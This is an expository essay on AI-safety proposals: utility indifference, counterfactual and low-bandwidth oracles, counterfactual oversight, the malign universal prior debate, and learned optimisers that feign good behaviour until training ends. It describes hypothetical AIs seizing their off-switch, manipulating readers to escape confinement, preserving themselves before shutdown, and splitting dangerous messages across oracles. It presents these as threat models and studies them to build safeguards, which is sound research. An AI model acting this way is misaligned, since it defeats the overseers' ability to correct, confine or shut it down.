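Armstrong's remedy grew out of work on a different problem. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with explosives attached to it and a person ready to detonate them if it turned against humanity. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. It would have less reason to do so if it valued an explosion and a failed detonation equally.

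To arrange this, Armstrong made the detonation depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. The explosives almost certainly go off, which is X = 1, but there is a small chance that they fail, which is X = 0. The AI's utility function u stays the same except in worlds where X = 1. There it becomes

v = u − U₁ + U₀,

where U₁ and U₀ are the average utilities of the X = 1 and X = 0 worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. If the AI expects a utility of 5 from an explosion and 100 from a failure, the correction adds 95 to every world with an explosion. The AI then expects 100 either way, and until the measurement it acts as if the explosives were certain to fail.

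The condition about shared history mattered in the discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, where a commenter tried to exploit the correction with a lottery ticket. In the commenter's example, an agent that is indifferent to dying arranges to be killed if it loses. It then survives almost only in worlds where it won, so the correction seems to make dying as good as winning. Armstrong answered, and the commenter agreed, that the correction compares only worlds that are identical up to the random event. By then the agent has already lost the lottery in both worlds, so dying is worth no more than losing and surviving.

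Armstrong suggested in the same discussion that designers could apply the method to an oracle. They would send its answers through a channel with a tiny chance of deleting them unread, and make the oracle indifferent to whether this happens. The oracle would then choose its answers as if nobody would read them. Designers could get much the same behaviour by making the oracle certain that the channel will delete its answer. Armstrong disliked this version because every delivered answer would show the oracle that something it considered impossible had happened.

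Several commenters doubted that designers could find and edit the utility function. One added that if designers could read it, they could check whether it preferred good outcomes. Armstrong replied that knowing what a function is is completely different from knowing what it will lead to. This answers the commenter, but it doesn't help with a language model, which has no separate utility function to edit. The 2017 proposal requires less of designers, who only have to control when the system receives a reward.

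### Oversight that happens only sometimes

Between 2014 and 2016, Christiano worked on a similar idea for a different reason. He wanted people to oversee far more decisions than they have time to look at. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, as in his act-based version of a genie, a system usually predicts the overseer's answer instead of asking for it. A weak system may still have to ask regularly, but many similar systems can share the answers, so each one could need very little of the overseer's time. Christiano thought this removed some, but not all, of the worries about automation.

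*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains how the occasional checks should work. Developers normally collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then put it to use. The world may change in the meantime, or the examples may contain a coincidence, as in the parable of the tank detector that learned to recognise the weather. Under counterfactual oversight, the system first decides what to do, and a random draw then determines whether a person labels that case for training. If the system can't predict the draw, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the others.

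Christiano admitted that this is close to what careful developers already do and that the strict version would usually be overkill. He valued it as a check on what would happen with much stronger systems. He had expected that a training process involving people could not define correct behaviour for a sophisticated AI, but this argument largely changed his mind. But the guarantee is only about average behaviour. If people label one decision in 100, a system that makes a single disastrous decision has a 99% chance of making it on an unlabelled case.

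The connection to Armstrong's work was not obvious at the time. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that counterfactual oversight is a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people. Christiano used the random draw to make training resemble use, but Armstrong also needed it to provide occasions on which the prediction could not affect the outcome.

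### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

In *Three Oracle designs*, Armstrong (2016) shared a draft, "Good and safe uses of AI Oracles", which covered three ways to get useful information from an oracle safely. The later paper with O'Rourke presents two. As a deliberate worst case, it assumes that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, can always find at least one answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it, and would get the highest possible reward by escaping.

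The counterfactual oracle works as follows.

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure, called E, has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens, scores the answer and pays the reward.

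The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives accurate answers the best average score. If people read the answer, the reward is 0 whatever they do with it, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. It does best by giving the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

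Suppose the newspaper's machine works this way, with a 1% chance of erasure. After an erasure, the paper prints no forecast and the chance of a run stays at 10%. Announcing 10% gives an expected reward of −0.0009, while announcing 100% gives −0.009, so it announces 10%. If the paper prints this forecast, the true chance rises to 18%. The forecast is then wrong by eight percentage points but does little damage.

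| Announcement | What leads to it | True chance of a run once people read it | Average Brier penalty if scored after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Maximising the published score (tied) | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | Counterfactual oracle | 18% | 0.15 |
| 50% | Repeated retraining on outcomes | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | Maximising the published score (tied) | 90% | 0.10 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 imaginary companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did see it. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public forecasts. Had it learned from public outcomes instead, it could have settled on 10.5 for the same company,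 because a public forecast of 10.5 would lead to a profit of 10.5.

The experiment illustrates the formula but doesn't test whether the design stops manipulation. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and could not have planned to influence anyone.

### Choosing from a short list

The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what an oracle can say. People list answers they believe are safe, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. If people can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can also allow any shorter message.

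The oracle might pick the share that will do best over the next week from a list of n shares. Its reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the share's eventual rank. With five shares, the oracle gets 1 for picking the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. People read this answer before the outcome is known, so the problem of self-fulfilling predictions returns. If investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names, it can pick the share whose price will rise most in response.

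Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer when the oracle is silent is still the best after people hear it. The question about the bank run does not meet this condition. If the oracle can say only "run" or "no run", and readers treat these as probabilities of 100% and 0%, each answer is right 90% of the time. The oracle could therefore pick an answer at random, and its choice would largely decide whether the bank survives.

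Short lists have an advantage for questions that are hard to score automatically. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of 20 research projects to fund. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turned out. The foundation's judgement can be entirely subjective, and it doesn't have to define success in advance. A counterfactual oracle needs a precise question because a program has to score its answer.

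The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could split a dangerous message across many individually harmless answers. The same danger arises with several oracles. If people consider a 5-bit answer safe but need 10 bits to choose among 1,024 possibilities, they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can't, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both released.

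### What erasure costs

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is sometimes what people want to know. A city can judge how urgent a flood warning is from a forecast of how many people the flood would kill without one. But an answer about a new treatment is useful only if doctors test the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased, because otherwise the automatic system has no result to score the answer against.

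Rare erasures also provide little training data. With a 1% chance of erasure, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Making erasures more common would speed this up, but people would lose more of the answers they wanted.

Very rare erasures cause a further problem, because people may behave strangely when one happens. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, describes this problem for methods that rely on very unlikely events. If something with a one in a billion chance happens, people may conclude that they have misunderstood the world, or they may ignore it and immediately try again. The post suggests a chance of about one in 100, which is high enough for people to plan for the event. A newspaper could decide beforehand what to print in a week without a forecast, and the oracle's answer would then describe a fairly normal week.

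Responding to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle is also a mistake because the first oracle's scored answers then describe a world in which everybody read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, but the same problem can arise without anyone asking twice. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle that erases 1% of its answers, at independent times, and readers respond to the average of the forecasts they see. When the first oracle's answer is erased, readers still see the second's 99% of the time. If the two oracles learn to announce the same figure x, it must satisfy x = 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.8x, which gives about 48%. Both oracles have followed the design, and neither gains from its own influence, but their forecasts end up close to the 50% that the design was supposed to avoid. Erasing both answers at the same times would bring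 the forecasts back to 10%, but rival newspapers would have to coordinate to do this.

The most serious limit is that the design depends on the oracle's goal. An oracle that maximizes its total score over many weeks could use this week's published answer to make next week's events easier to predict. It would receive 0 for that answer, but its total score would be higher. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle maximizes only the reward for the current episode. As with any reward, training may not produce a system that has this goal.

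They also assume that the confinement works, that people can shut the oracle down, and that it can't tamper with the automatic scorer. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objects that the oracle needs some time to think and train, and that a sufficiently intelligent one might use that time to preserve itself elsewhere before the shutdown. The reward formula doesn't protect against this. It removes the reward incentive to manipulate readers, but an oracle with goals other than its reward may have other reasons to manipulate them.

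### The 2019 contest

In July 2019 Armstrong posted *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions that would make the designs useful. In his own example, people use a counterfactual oracle to choose a team to fund. They commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year if the oracle's answer is erased, and to comparing them at the end. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the other. If they get to read the answer, they can fund that team straight away.

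Wei Dai won $350 for the best questions for a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong wrote in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020) that the best suggestions used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by asking what people would have achieved if they had done it. For example, someone could ask what a mathematician would write after spending a year on a problem. If an erasure happens, the mathematician spends the year on it and the automatic system compares the result with the oracle's answer. Otherwise, the mathematician gets the predicted result immediately.

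The oracle then becomes an imitator. This avoids much of the trouble with forecasts, because the answer is supposed to replace the mathematician's work, so it doesn't matter that the mathematician never does it. But it also brings back the difficulties of imitation, such as how to score a proof that differs from the mathematician's but is just as good. And if one question in 100 takes a year of real work, even a modest set of training examples would be extremely expensive.

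### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers encountered the same problem, which they call performative prediction, in ordinary applications such as route planners whose advice changes the traffic. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, credits Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020, and traces the basic mathematics to work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. A newer survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, then change the data it has to predict by deploying it. Researchers in the field look for models that do well on the data that results from their use.

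Two of its concepts apply to the bank example. A "performatively optimal" model has the lowest error after accounting for its own influence, and a "performatively stable" one is the best response to the data it brings about. With the Brier score, the optimal announcements are 0% and 100%, the stable one is 50%, and the counterfactual oracle's 10% is neither. Much of the field aims for low error, whereas Armstrong was willing to accept an inaccurate forecast to remove the incentive to influence people.

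*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives some support to Armstrong's choice. Perdomo proved that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions affect them, but he also showed that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the newspaper example, the accurate prediction is 50%, and announcing it makes the disaster much more likely.

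The 2023 survey also discusses how much power a predictor has over the people it makes predictions about, and suggests that measuring this power could help antitrust investigations. In the bank example, this power is the 0.8 in the formula. If it were 0.1, the fixed point would be about 11% and a false alarm would rarely come true. A forecaster with few readers has little of this power, but a system that advises many millions of people may have more.

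The problem applies only indirectly to a base language model, because its answers during pretraining are in effect unread and can't change documents that people have already written.

But a fixed archive doesn't determine how a system will behave once people read its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post from January 2023, calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own predictions and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. Suppose a machine learns from a century of banking records. A consequence-blind machine estimates the chance of a bank run as if it had said nothing, while a consequence-aware one picks the figure that will score best once published. Nobody in the records read either machine's forecasts, so both fit the data equally well and start to differ only when the newspaper prints one. As with Cohen and Hutter's two models of what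 a predictor's actions affect, developers can't tell from the training data which kind of system they have built.

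## The 2016 argument that an ideal predictor could be hostile

Many programs can fit the same past data and still make different predictions about what comes next. Solomonoff induction is an idealized mathematical method for making predictions by weighing such programs against each other. In November 2016, Christiano argued in a blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", that even this ideal predictor could be hostile, because some of the programs it relies on would contain intelligent beings with plans of their own.

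### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction starts with every computer program and drops those whose output contradicts the data so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose the data so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the chance that the next bit is 0 is 8/9, or about 89%. If the next bit is 0, the second program no longer fits. In the full version infinitely many programs fit, but the long ones have very little weight. The "universal prior" in Christiano's title is the set of probabilities that these weights give before any data arrives.

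*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites Hutter's result that, when some program generates the data without any randomness, the method's wrong predictions number at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the programming language alters this limit only by a constant. But the guarantee doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so a predictor could be right a billion times, be wrong on the one day a government relies on it, and still satisfy the guarantee.

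No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the method ignores how long a program takes to run. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the odd effects of ignoring running time. Suppose someone wants to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universe simulation may well be the shortest of these programs, because a universe can start from a very simple state, although the program must also specify where to find the person. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating this one. If that universe has simpler laws, this program could be the shortest of all.

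Xu compares this to an imaginary programming language that works like Python, except that programmers must type every letter of a command ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

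### Christiano's argument

Christiano imagined people in 2020 building a camera for an AI, applying Solomonoff induction to the camera's data, and using the predictions to make economically significant decisions.

1. The honest explanation of the data is fairly long. It has to contain the laws of physics and also say where in the universe to find this particular camera.
2. A very short program can generate an entire universe with simple laws. If it runs for long enough, intelligent life will probably appear somewhere and spread. Christiano expected that a Turing machine, a bare mathematical model of a computer, might need only two to four internal states to produce a universe hospitable to life.
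3. The program also needs a rule for turning its universe into a string of bits, such as reading one location at regular intervals.
4. The beings in this universe work out their physics and notice how simple it is. They realise that programs containing them carry weight in the universal prior. They look for the locations that a short program would be most likely to read, and take control of those.
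5. They search for places in other universes where somebody is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They pick one at random and broadcast the data that the predictor there is receiving.
6. Some of these beings happen to pick the camera of 2020. Their program now fits the camera's data as well as the honest one does.
7. They keep broadcasting accurate data until a decision comes up that they care about. Then they broadcast something false, which might, for example, lead people to build a machine that serves the beings.

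Not every civilisation has to behave like this. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one does adds only about 10 bits to the length of the explanation. The beings also give up little, since they need to control only a few locations and can live as usual everywhere else.

Christiano thought that beings like these probably made up the largest part of the universal prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone used it to make a meaningful decision. He was much less confident about real AI. A commenter under *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* notes that Christiano says several times in the 2016 post that the connection to practical algorithms is unclear. According to Cohen and Hutter, he considers it possible but unlikely that the argument is correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

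### Counting bits

Until the beings start altering their predictions, their program and the honest program fit the data equally well, so only the programs' lengths matter. Suppose the honest program takes 400 bits, most of them to pick out this camera from everything else in the universe. The beings have to pick out the camera too, but they choose only among data streams that affect important decisions. If those streams have a quadrillionth of the total weight, ignoring all the others saves about 50 bits, so the beings need about 350 bits to pick out the camera.

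The beings' program also needs extra bits to specify their universe, the location it reads and their decision to try this. If this overhead is 40 bits, their program takes 390 bits and has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. If it is 60 bits, the honest program has 1,024 times the weight of theirs. In general, the beings' weight divided by the honest program's weight is 2^(S − O), where S is the number of bits they save and O is their overhead. In this example, adding 20 bits of overhead, less than three characters of ordinary text, changes the predictor from one that the beings almost completely control to one they hardly affect.

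Xu tried to estimate the overhead using the Game of Life, the simple simulated universe from Yudkowsky's glider problem. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented the game in as little as 6 bytes. Xu added a starting pattern and a rule for reading out bits, which brought the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Describing the circumstances of an important decision might take a million bytes or more, so Xu concluded that the beings have a wide margin.

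That comparison is less favourable to the beings than it looks, because their program has to account for the same circumstances. Xu estimates that they save 20 to 30 bits by ignoring predictors that use an unsuitable programming language, and another 10 by ignoring unimportant decisions. Together these come to at most 40 bits, well below 128. For the argument to work on these figures, the beings must save much more by ignoring the places where nobody uses such a predictor. Xu describes this saving but doesn't estimate it separately.

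In Christiano's argument, the program contains only the laws of a universe and a rule for reading predictions from it. It needs no extra code to turn hostile, because the change follows from what the universe's inhabitants want, just as a program that simulates the Earth would not need a separate line for each war. The argument therefore avoids a common objection, that a program that predicts accurately and then turns hostile must be longer than one that keeps predicting accurately. The objection applies when somebody has to write the change into the program. Cohen and colleagues' 2025 proof about penalties toward a base model uses programs of that kind and counts the change as extra bits.

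Another objection is that the beings would interfere with each other, since different civilisations would want different things. Xu replies that a single simple universe might have most of the influence on any given decision. Even if 100 universes were equally influential, each could act with 1% probability and still get a hundredth of the benefit on average.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a harder problem. The beings live inside an ordinary program, and no ordinary program can compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use a workable substitute. That substitute would have to favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a universe for billions of years before it outputs anything is extremely slow. The beings can therefore influence the universal prior but can't work out how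 to use that influence, and they have hardly any influence over the predictors they can simulate.

A commenter replied that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this without building a copy of the government. That seems right for a rough understanding of a predictor, but it is less clear that such an understanding would be enough to reproduce a camera's data bit by bit and then choose the right moment to deviate. The commenter also conceded that a predictor using its computing power as efficiently as possible should not have this problem, since no program inside it could predict better than the alternatives.

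### Cohen and Hutter's simpler explanation

Cohen and Hutter published their answer in November 2025. They accept that the beings are a coherent explanation of the data but deny that they are a simple one. If the beings choose at random from a distribution over important worlds that somebody could exploit, another program could sample from that distribution directly. That program would never betray anyone, and it would get the same saving without having to describe a universe, its inhabitants or their plans.

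Cohen had already debated this with Christiano online in 2021, and had given rough estimates of how many bits each explanation needs:

| What the program must specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| They emerge before their program has output anything | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to broadcast data from important decisions | 15 |
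| They decide to betray the people using it | 5 |
| **Total for the beings** | **96** |
| **Sampling the same data directly** | **30** |

On these figures, direct sampling gets 2^66 (roughly 70 billion billion) times as much weight as the beings. But Cohen gave wide ranges, such as 18 to 150 bits for controlling the output and 18 to 100 for direct sampling.

The third row was the most contentious. Cohen argued that the beings have no evidence about which part of their world the program reads, because nothing they can observe depends on it. Christiano answered that they could send the same message through many locations at once. Nearly all possible reading rules would miss their signals, but nearly all would also miss an ordinary camera. He also proposed replacing the first three rows with a program that searches universes for signals deliberately made easy to find. He thought this search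 would be simpler to specify than a search for important predictions. Cohen's first guess was that the two were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, which is still a factor of about 250 to 33,000.

"Data that affects an important decision" is a short phrase in English, but a program needs an exact test for what counts as a decision and what makes it important. The program that produces the beings doesn't need this test, because the beings evolve and then work out which data affects important decisions. This is the best reason to doubt that direct sampling is simpler. Cohen and Hutter don't write either program, so their claim, like Christiano's, is an intuition about program length.

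Christiano introduced the beings by pointing out that an honest explanation has to locate the camera, which makes it long enough that a shorter explanation could exist. Cohen and Hutter's other objection, which is easier to settle, is that the beings also have to locate the camera, since they are unlikely to pick it by chance. Cohen and Hutter are right that this lengthens both explanations. Christiano's argument still works only if restricting the beings' choice of camera shortens their explanation by more than including the beings lengthens it.

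Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings really were the simplest explanation of a camera's data, people should also believe that such beings are producing their own experiences. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a similar intuition, that if an ideal reasoner takes the beings seriously, then everyone else should too, and nobody has been attacked. Its author partly gave this up after discussions at a conference, because the beings take into account that somebody is using Solomonoff induction to predict, while Solomonoff induction itself does not. This gives the beings an advantage that doesn't come from understanding the camera better.

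*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests removing this advantage by designing a predictor that takes its own use into account. It warns that alien civilisations might then build such predictors and feed them plausible data, which it calls "simulation warfare".

### Would a good imitator take over the world?

Cohen and Hutter also make a general argument that imitation is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes an advanced imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to justify every step of their argument.

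Critics reply that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to. History has many examples of people who sought as much power as they could get, but none of what a person does when total control is within reach. One critic agreed that imitators are probably safe, but thought this was because they would not become powerful enough to take over. That would be a poor guarantee in the long run, since developers want to make their systems more capable.

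The reply weakens the first half of the case more than the second. People's reluctance to kill everyone, including their own families, doesn't depend on a lack of opportunity. But an imitator that seized power and kept people alive would still be a disaster, and the critics seem right that the evidence on this point is thin. A defender of the paper argued that few people who received $10 million would take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion. One critic would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could get and keep it.

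Cohen and Hutter rebut the 2008 argument that answering questions requires goals, along with several arguments that apply more closely to language models. In 2019, David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first description instead of the second. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to fit all of its data, which makes the two descriptions easy to tell apart. Even people who agonise over a document for hours don't first seize the world's resources to make sure it is perfect.

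In a 2022 story by Gwern, an AI comes to think it is the villain of a story about AI and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author can write a working plan to conquer the world. This reply holds for a faithful imitator, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms, since people can write convincing fraudulent emails and so can an imitator.

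Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects. If the system uses such a routine to plan how a simulated manager would order computers, it outputs a prediction of the emails the manager would type. Those emails order nothing unless another program sends them, as happens in the agents that developers now build from language models.

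### Learned optimisers

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a similar danger in systems that people actually train. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they argued that training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own. If the network understood that training would change it if it performed poorly, it could perform well until training ended and then pursue that goal. A commenter on the 2016 universal-prior argument described it as the same problem applied to Solomonoff induction.

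*Notes on Learning the Prior* connects the two through Christiano's later claim that neural networks use the "wrong" prior. Some final goals are very simple to describe, and a system with such a goal may predict well only because that serves the goal. Training that favours networks with simple descriptions might find such a system, which could stop predicting honestly once it no longer expects to be corrected.

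The 2019 version is much more plausible because it needs no alien civilisations and no search through every program. *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that a large enough convolutional network, a type often used for images, could simulate the Game of Life and so has Christiano's original problem too. But a network does far too little computation per prediction for life to evolve in the simulation.

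Cohen and Hutter doubt that the 2019 argument applies to imitators. Its examples involve reinforcement learning, where a system's actions have consequences that it can learn about. An agent inside an imitator would have no particular reason to believe that it will still exist after the next adjustment to the network, let alone that it will one day leave training. They say it would also have nothing useful to do during training, because another part of the network would have to predict the human and the agent would only approve the result. Each adjustment should therefore tend to weaken the agent and reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. They admit that this depends on the network's design and that the argument is not conclusive, particularly if the agent and the predictor share parameters.

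Christiano was right that accurate predictions don't show why a system makes them. This holds for predictors in general, even if one rejects the argument about beings in other universes. But counting the bits in the shortest possible programs can't tell us how likely neural network training is to produce a predictor that is waiting for an important decision.

Work on trained models supports only a weaker claim, which Marks and colleagues made in 2026, that a predictor can learn to represent agents. The 2025 experiment with Mixtral doesn't support the stronger claim, because reinforcement learning gave the silent teacher its goal, and nothing suggests that the base model already had a hidden goal.

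## How close these proposals came to language models

None of the seven proposals matches a language model on all five questions from the background section. Nearly all describe a general system with no long-term goal built in. Few rely on human-made data, and none has a machine learn from many people's writing.

| Proposal | Ability comes from prediction | Learns from human-made data, above all text | Produces human-like answers or acts | No long-term goal by construction | General |
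|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI (2008–2012) | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tool AI (2012) | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval-directed agents (2014) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Act-based agents that imitate (2015–2016) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human imitators and quantilizers (2015–2016) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hostile ideal predictor (2016) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
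| Counterfactual oracles (2017) | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |

The first row describes the oracle that Yudkowsky, and later Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, had in mind. Two readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, imagined machines that would score better. One machine would forecast its next sense data. The other, imagined by Shane Legg, was a passive program that would only update a probability distribution. Both would get their ability from prediction and have no long-term goal, but neither reader suggested using human writing as the data.

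Karnofsky's tool and Christiano's approval-directed agent each combine a predictor with a search through possible actions, so only part of their ability comes from prediction. The approval-directed agent also learns from human judgements. One version relies on a component that handles ordinary sentences, though Christiano did not specify how to build it.

The ideal predictor of 2016 is the only one of the seven proposals that, like a base language model, does nothing but predict. It still resembles a language model less than the imitators do, because Christiano fed it camera data and was interested in what might be hidden among its hypotheses.

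The imitators proposed in 2015 and 2016 come closest to language models. MIRI's version takes questions in ordinary language and writes answers. But both MIRI and Christiano took their data from one trusted person, which limited how much the machine could learn and how capable it could become. Christiano tried to overcome that limit with amplification, and Taylor with quantilizers, whose utility function could contain a distant goal. Language models overcame much of it by learning from the writing of very many people.

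A "yes" is easiest to get in the goal column, because an author can meet that criterion by assumption. Armstrong and O'Rorke get theirs by assuming that the oracle's only goal is the reward for its current answer.

### Predictors as parts, and prediction as the source of ability

Most of the seven proposals use a predictor as a component. These either take a good predictor for granted or depend on somebody building one by other means. Karnofsky, for example, supposed that scientists would discover how people make predictions. None of the seven makes the much stronger claim that learning to predict human text would itself produce general ability, though a researcher in data compression had made it before any of them.

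Mahoney (1999) argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to convince a judge in a written conversation that it is a person. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the gap in "Roses are ___". But the game is easier because a machine can pass by always giving the most likely answer. If 70% of people say "flowers" and 20% say "red", a machine that always says "flowers" may fool the judge. To compress well, a program has to estimate both percentages accurately, because it gives shorter codes to more likely text.

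Experiments in which people guessed or bet on the next character had given an upper estimate of 1.3 bits of information per character of English. The best of the seven programs Mahoney tested needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*.

He also tested what the programs had picked up by swapping letters within words to disrupt the spelling, words to disrupt the grammar, and phrases to disrupt the meaning. These changes were reversible, so the text contained as much information as before. The better a program was at compression, the more it relied on grammar and meaning.

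Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, was arguing by August 2006 that modelling natural language is "AI-hard", meaning that solving it would solve every other text-based problem in AI. The 2009 version of the essay explains how to get answers from a model that only assigns probabilities to text. The probability of answer a to question q is

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If a model gives a question a probability of two in a billion, and the same question followed by "blue" one in a billion, it should answer "blue" half the time. A base language model answers questions in essentially this way.

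The essay accompanied a benchmark and a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia. Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI and later wrote with Cohen about the safety of imitation, funded the prize. In an online discussion, Rudiak-Gould (2006) doubted that the prize would inspire progress in AI. He pointed out that a compressed record of physics experiments might contain a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of randomness, so understanding the theory would save almost no space. Much of what makes text unpredictable is similarly random. But training can still reward understanding that lowers the total penalty only slightly, as long as it does so consistently.

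Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, though he thought it likely that anything a written test can check could be learned from words. For example, a blind person can say what colour the sky is because somebody has told them.

He chose a gigabyte of text partly because a person processes about that much language in a lifetime. He wrongly expected a much larger collection to produce worse models, since a program could simply count how often each phrase occurs. Anthropic reports training Claude Opus 5 on 10 trillion tokens, which is roughly 40,000 times as much text.

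In a later essay, *The Future of AI*, Mahoney recalled proposing in 1999 that text prediction was all a machine needed to pass the Turing test. He added that people at the time had "focused on the wrong risks", worrying about a hostile superintelligence rather than social isolation.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 provided the evidence that Mahoney lacked. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), starts from the difficulty of creating enough datasets to train a general system. Researchers usually taught a system each task separately, from its own dataset. A system needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, so a general system might need as many tasks, each with its own dataset.

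OpenAI instead trained models of several sizes to predict web pages, then measured how well they did on tasks they had not been specifically trained to do. Ordinary web text contains unlabelled examples of many tasks. For example, people write "TL;DR" after a long post and then summarise it, so training a model to predict such posts also gives it practice at summarising.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), whose authors include Dario Amodei, describes how OpenAI tested it by giving it each task purely as text, sometimes with a few worked examples, without adjusting its parameters for the task. Its results sometimes came close to those of systems trained for the task. It still did poorly on some datasets, but people found it hard to distinguish its news articles from human ones.

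The answer to all five questions is therefore "yes" for GPT-3. Its users could also switch it between tasks just by changing the prompt. Christiano had expected programmers to write code around a natural-language box, and Karnofsky had expected a program to build a new utility function for each request.

### Training in 2026

Developers now do more than train models to predict text, so current assistants fit the five questions less neatly than GPT-3 did. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes how developers try to influence a model's behaviour at every stage. Before pretraining, they select, filter or reweight the text. In later training, they use preferences that may come from another AI as well as from people. They can also restrict the model's behaviour while it is in use.

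Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly detailed account of how the company shapes the conduct of its Claude models. Anthropic first trains the base model on documents written by other models about how Claude should behave. It then uses conversations that show good answers to difficult questions, and finally reinforcement learning in a wide range of situations.

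The second and third steps resemble imitation and approval, and the 2017 work on learning from human preferences connects them to Christiano. But reinforcement learning also rewards success at programming and at tasks that take many steps. This weakens the case for answering "yes" to the fourth question, because the training objective may now reward an action for its much later effects.

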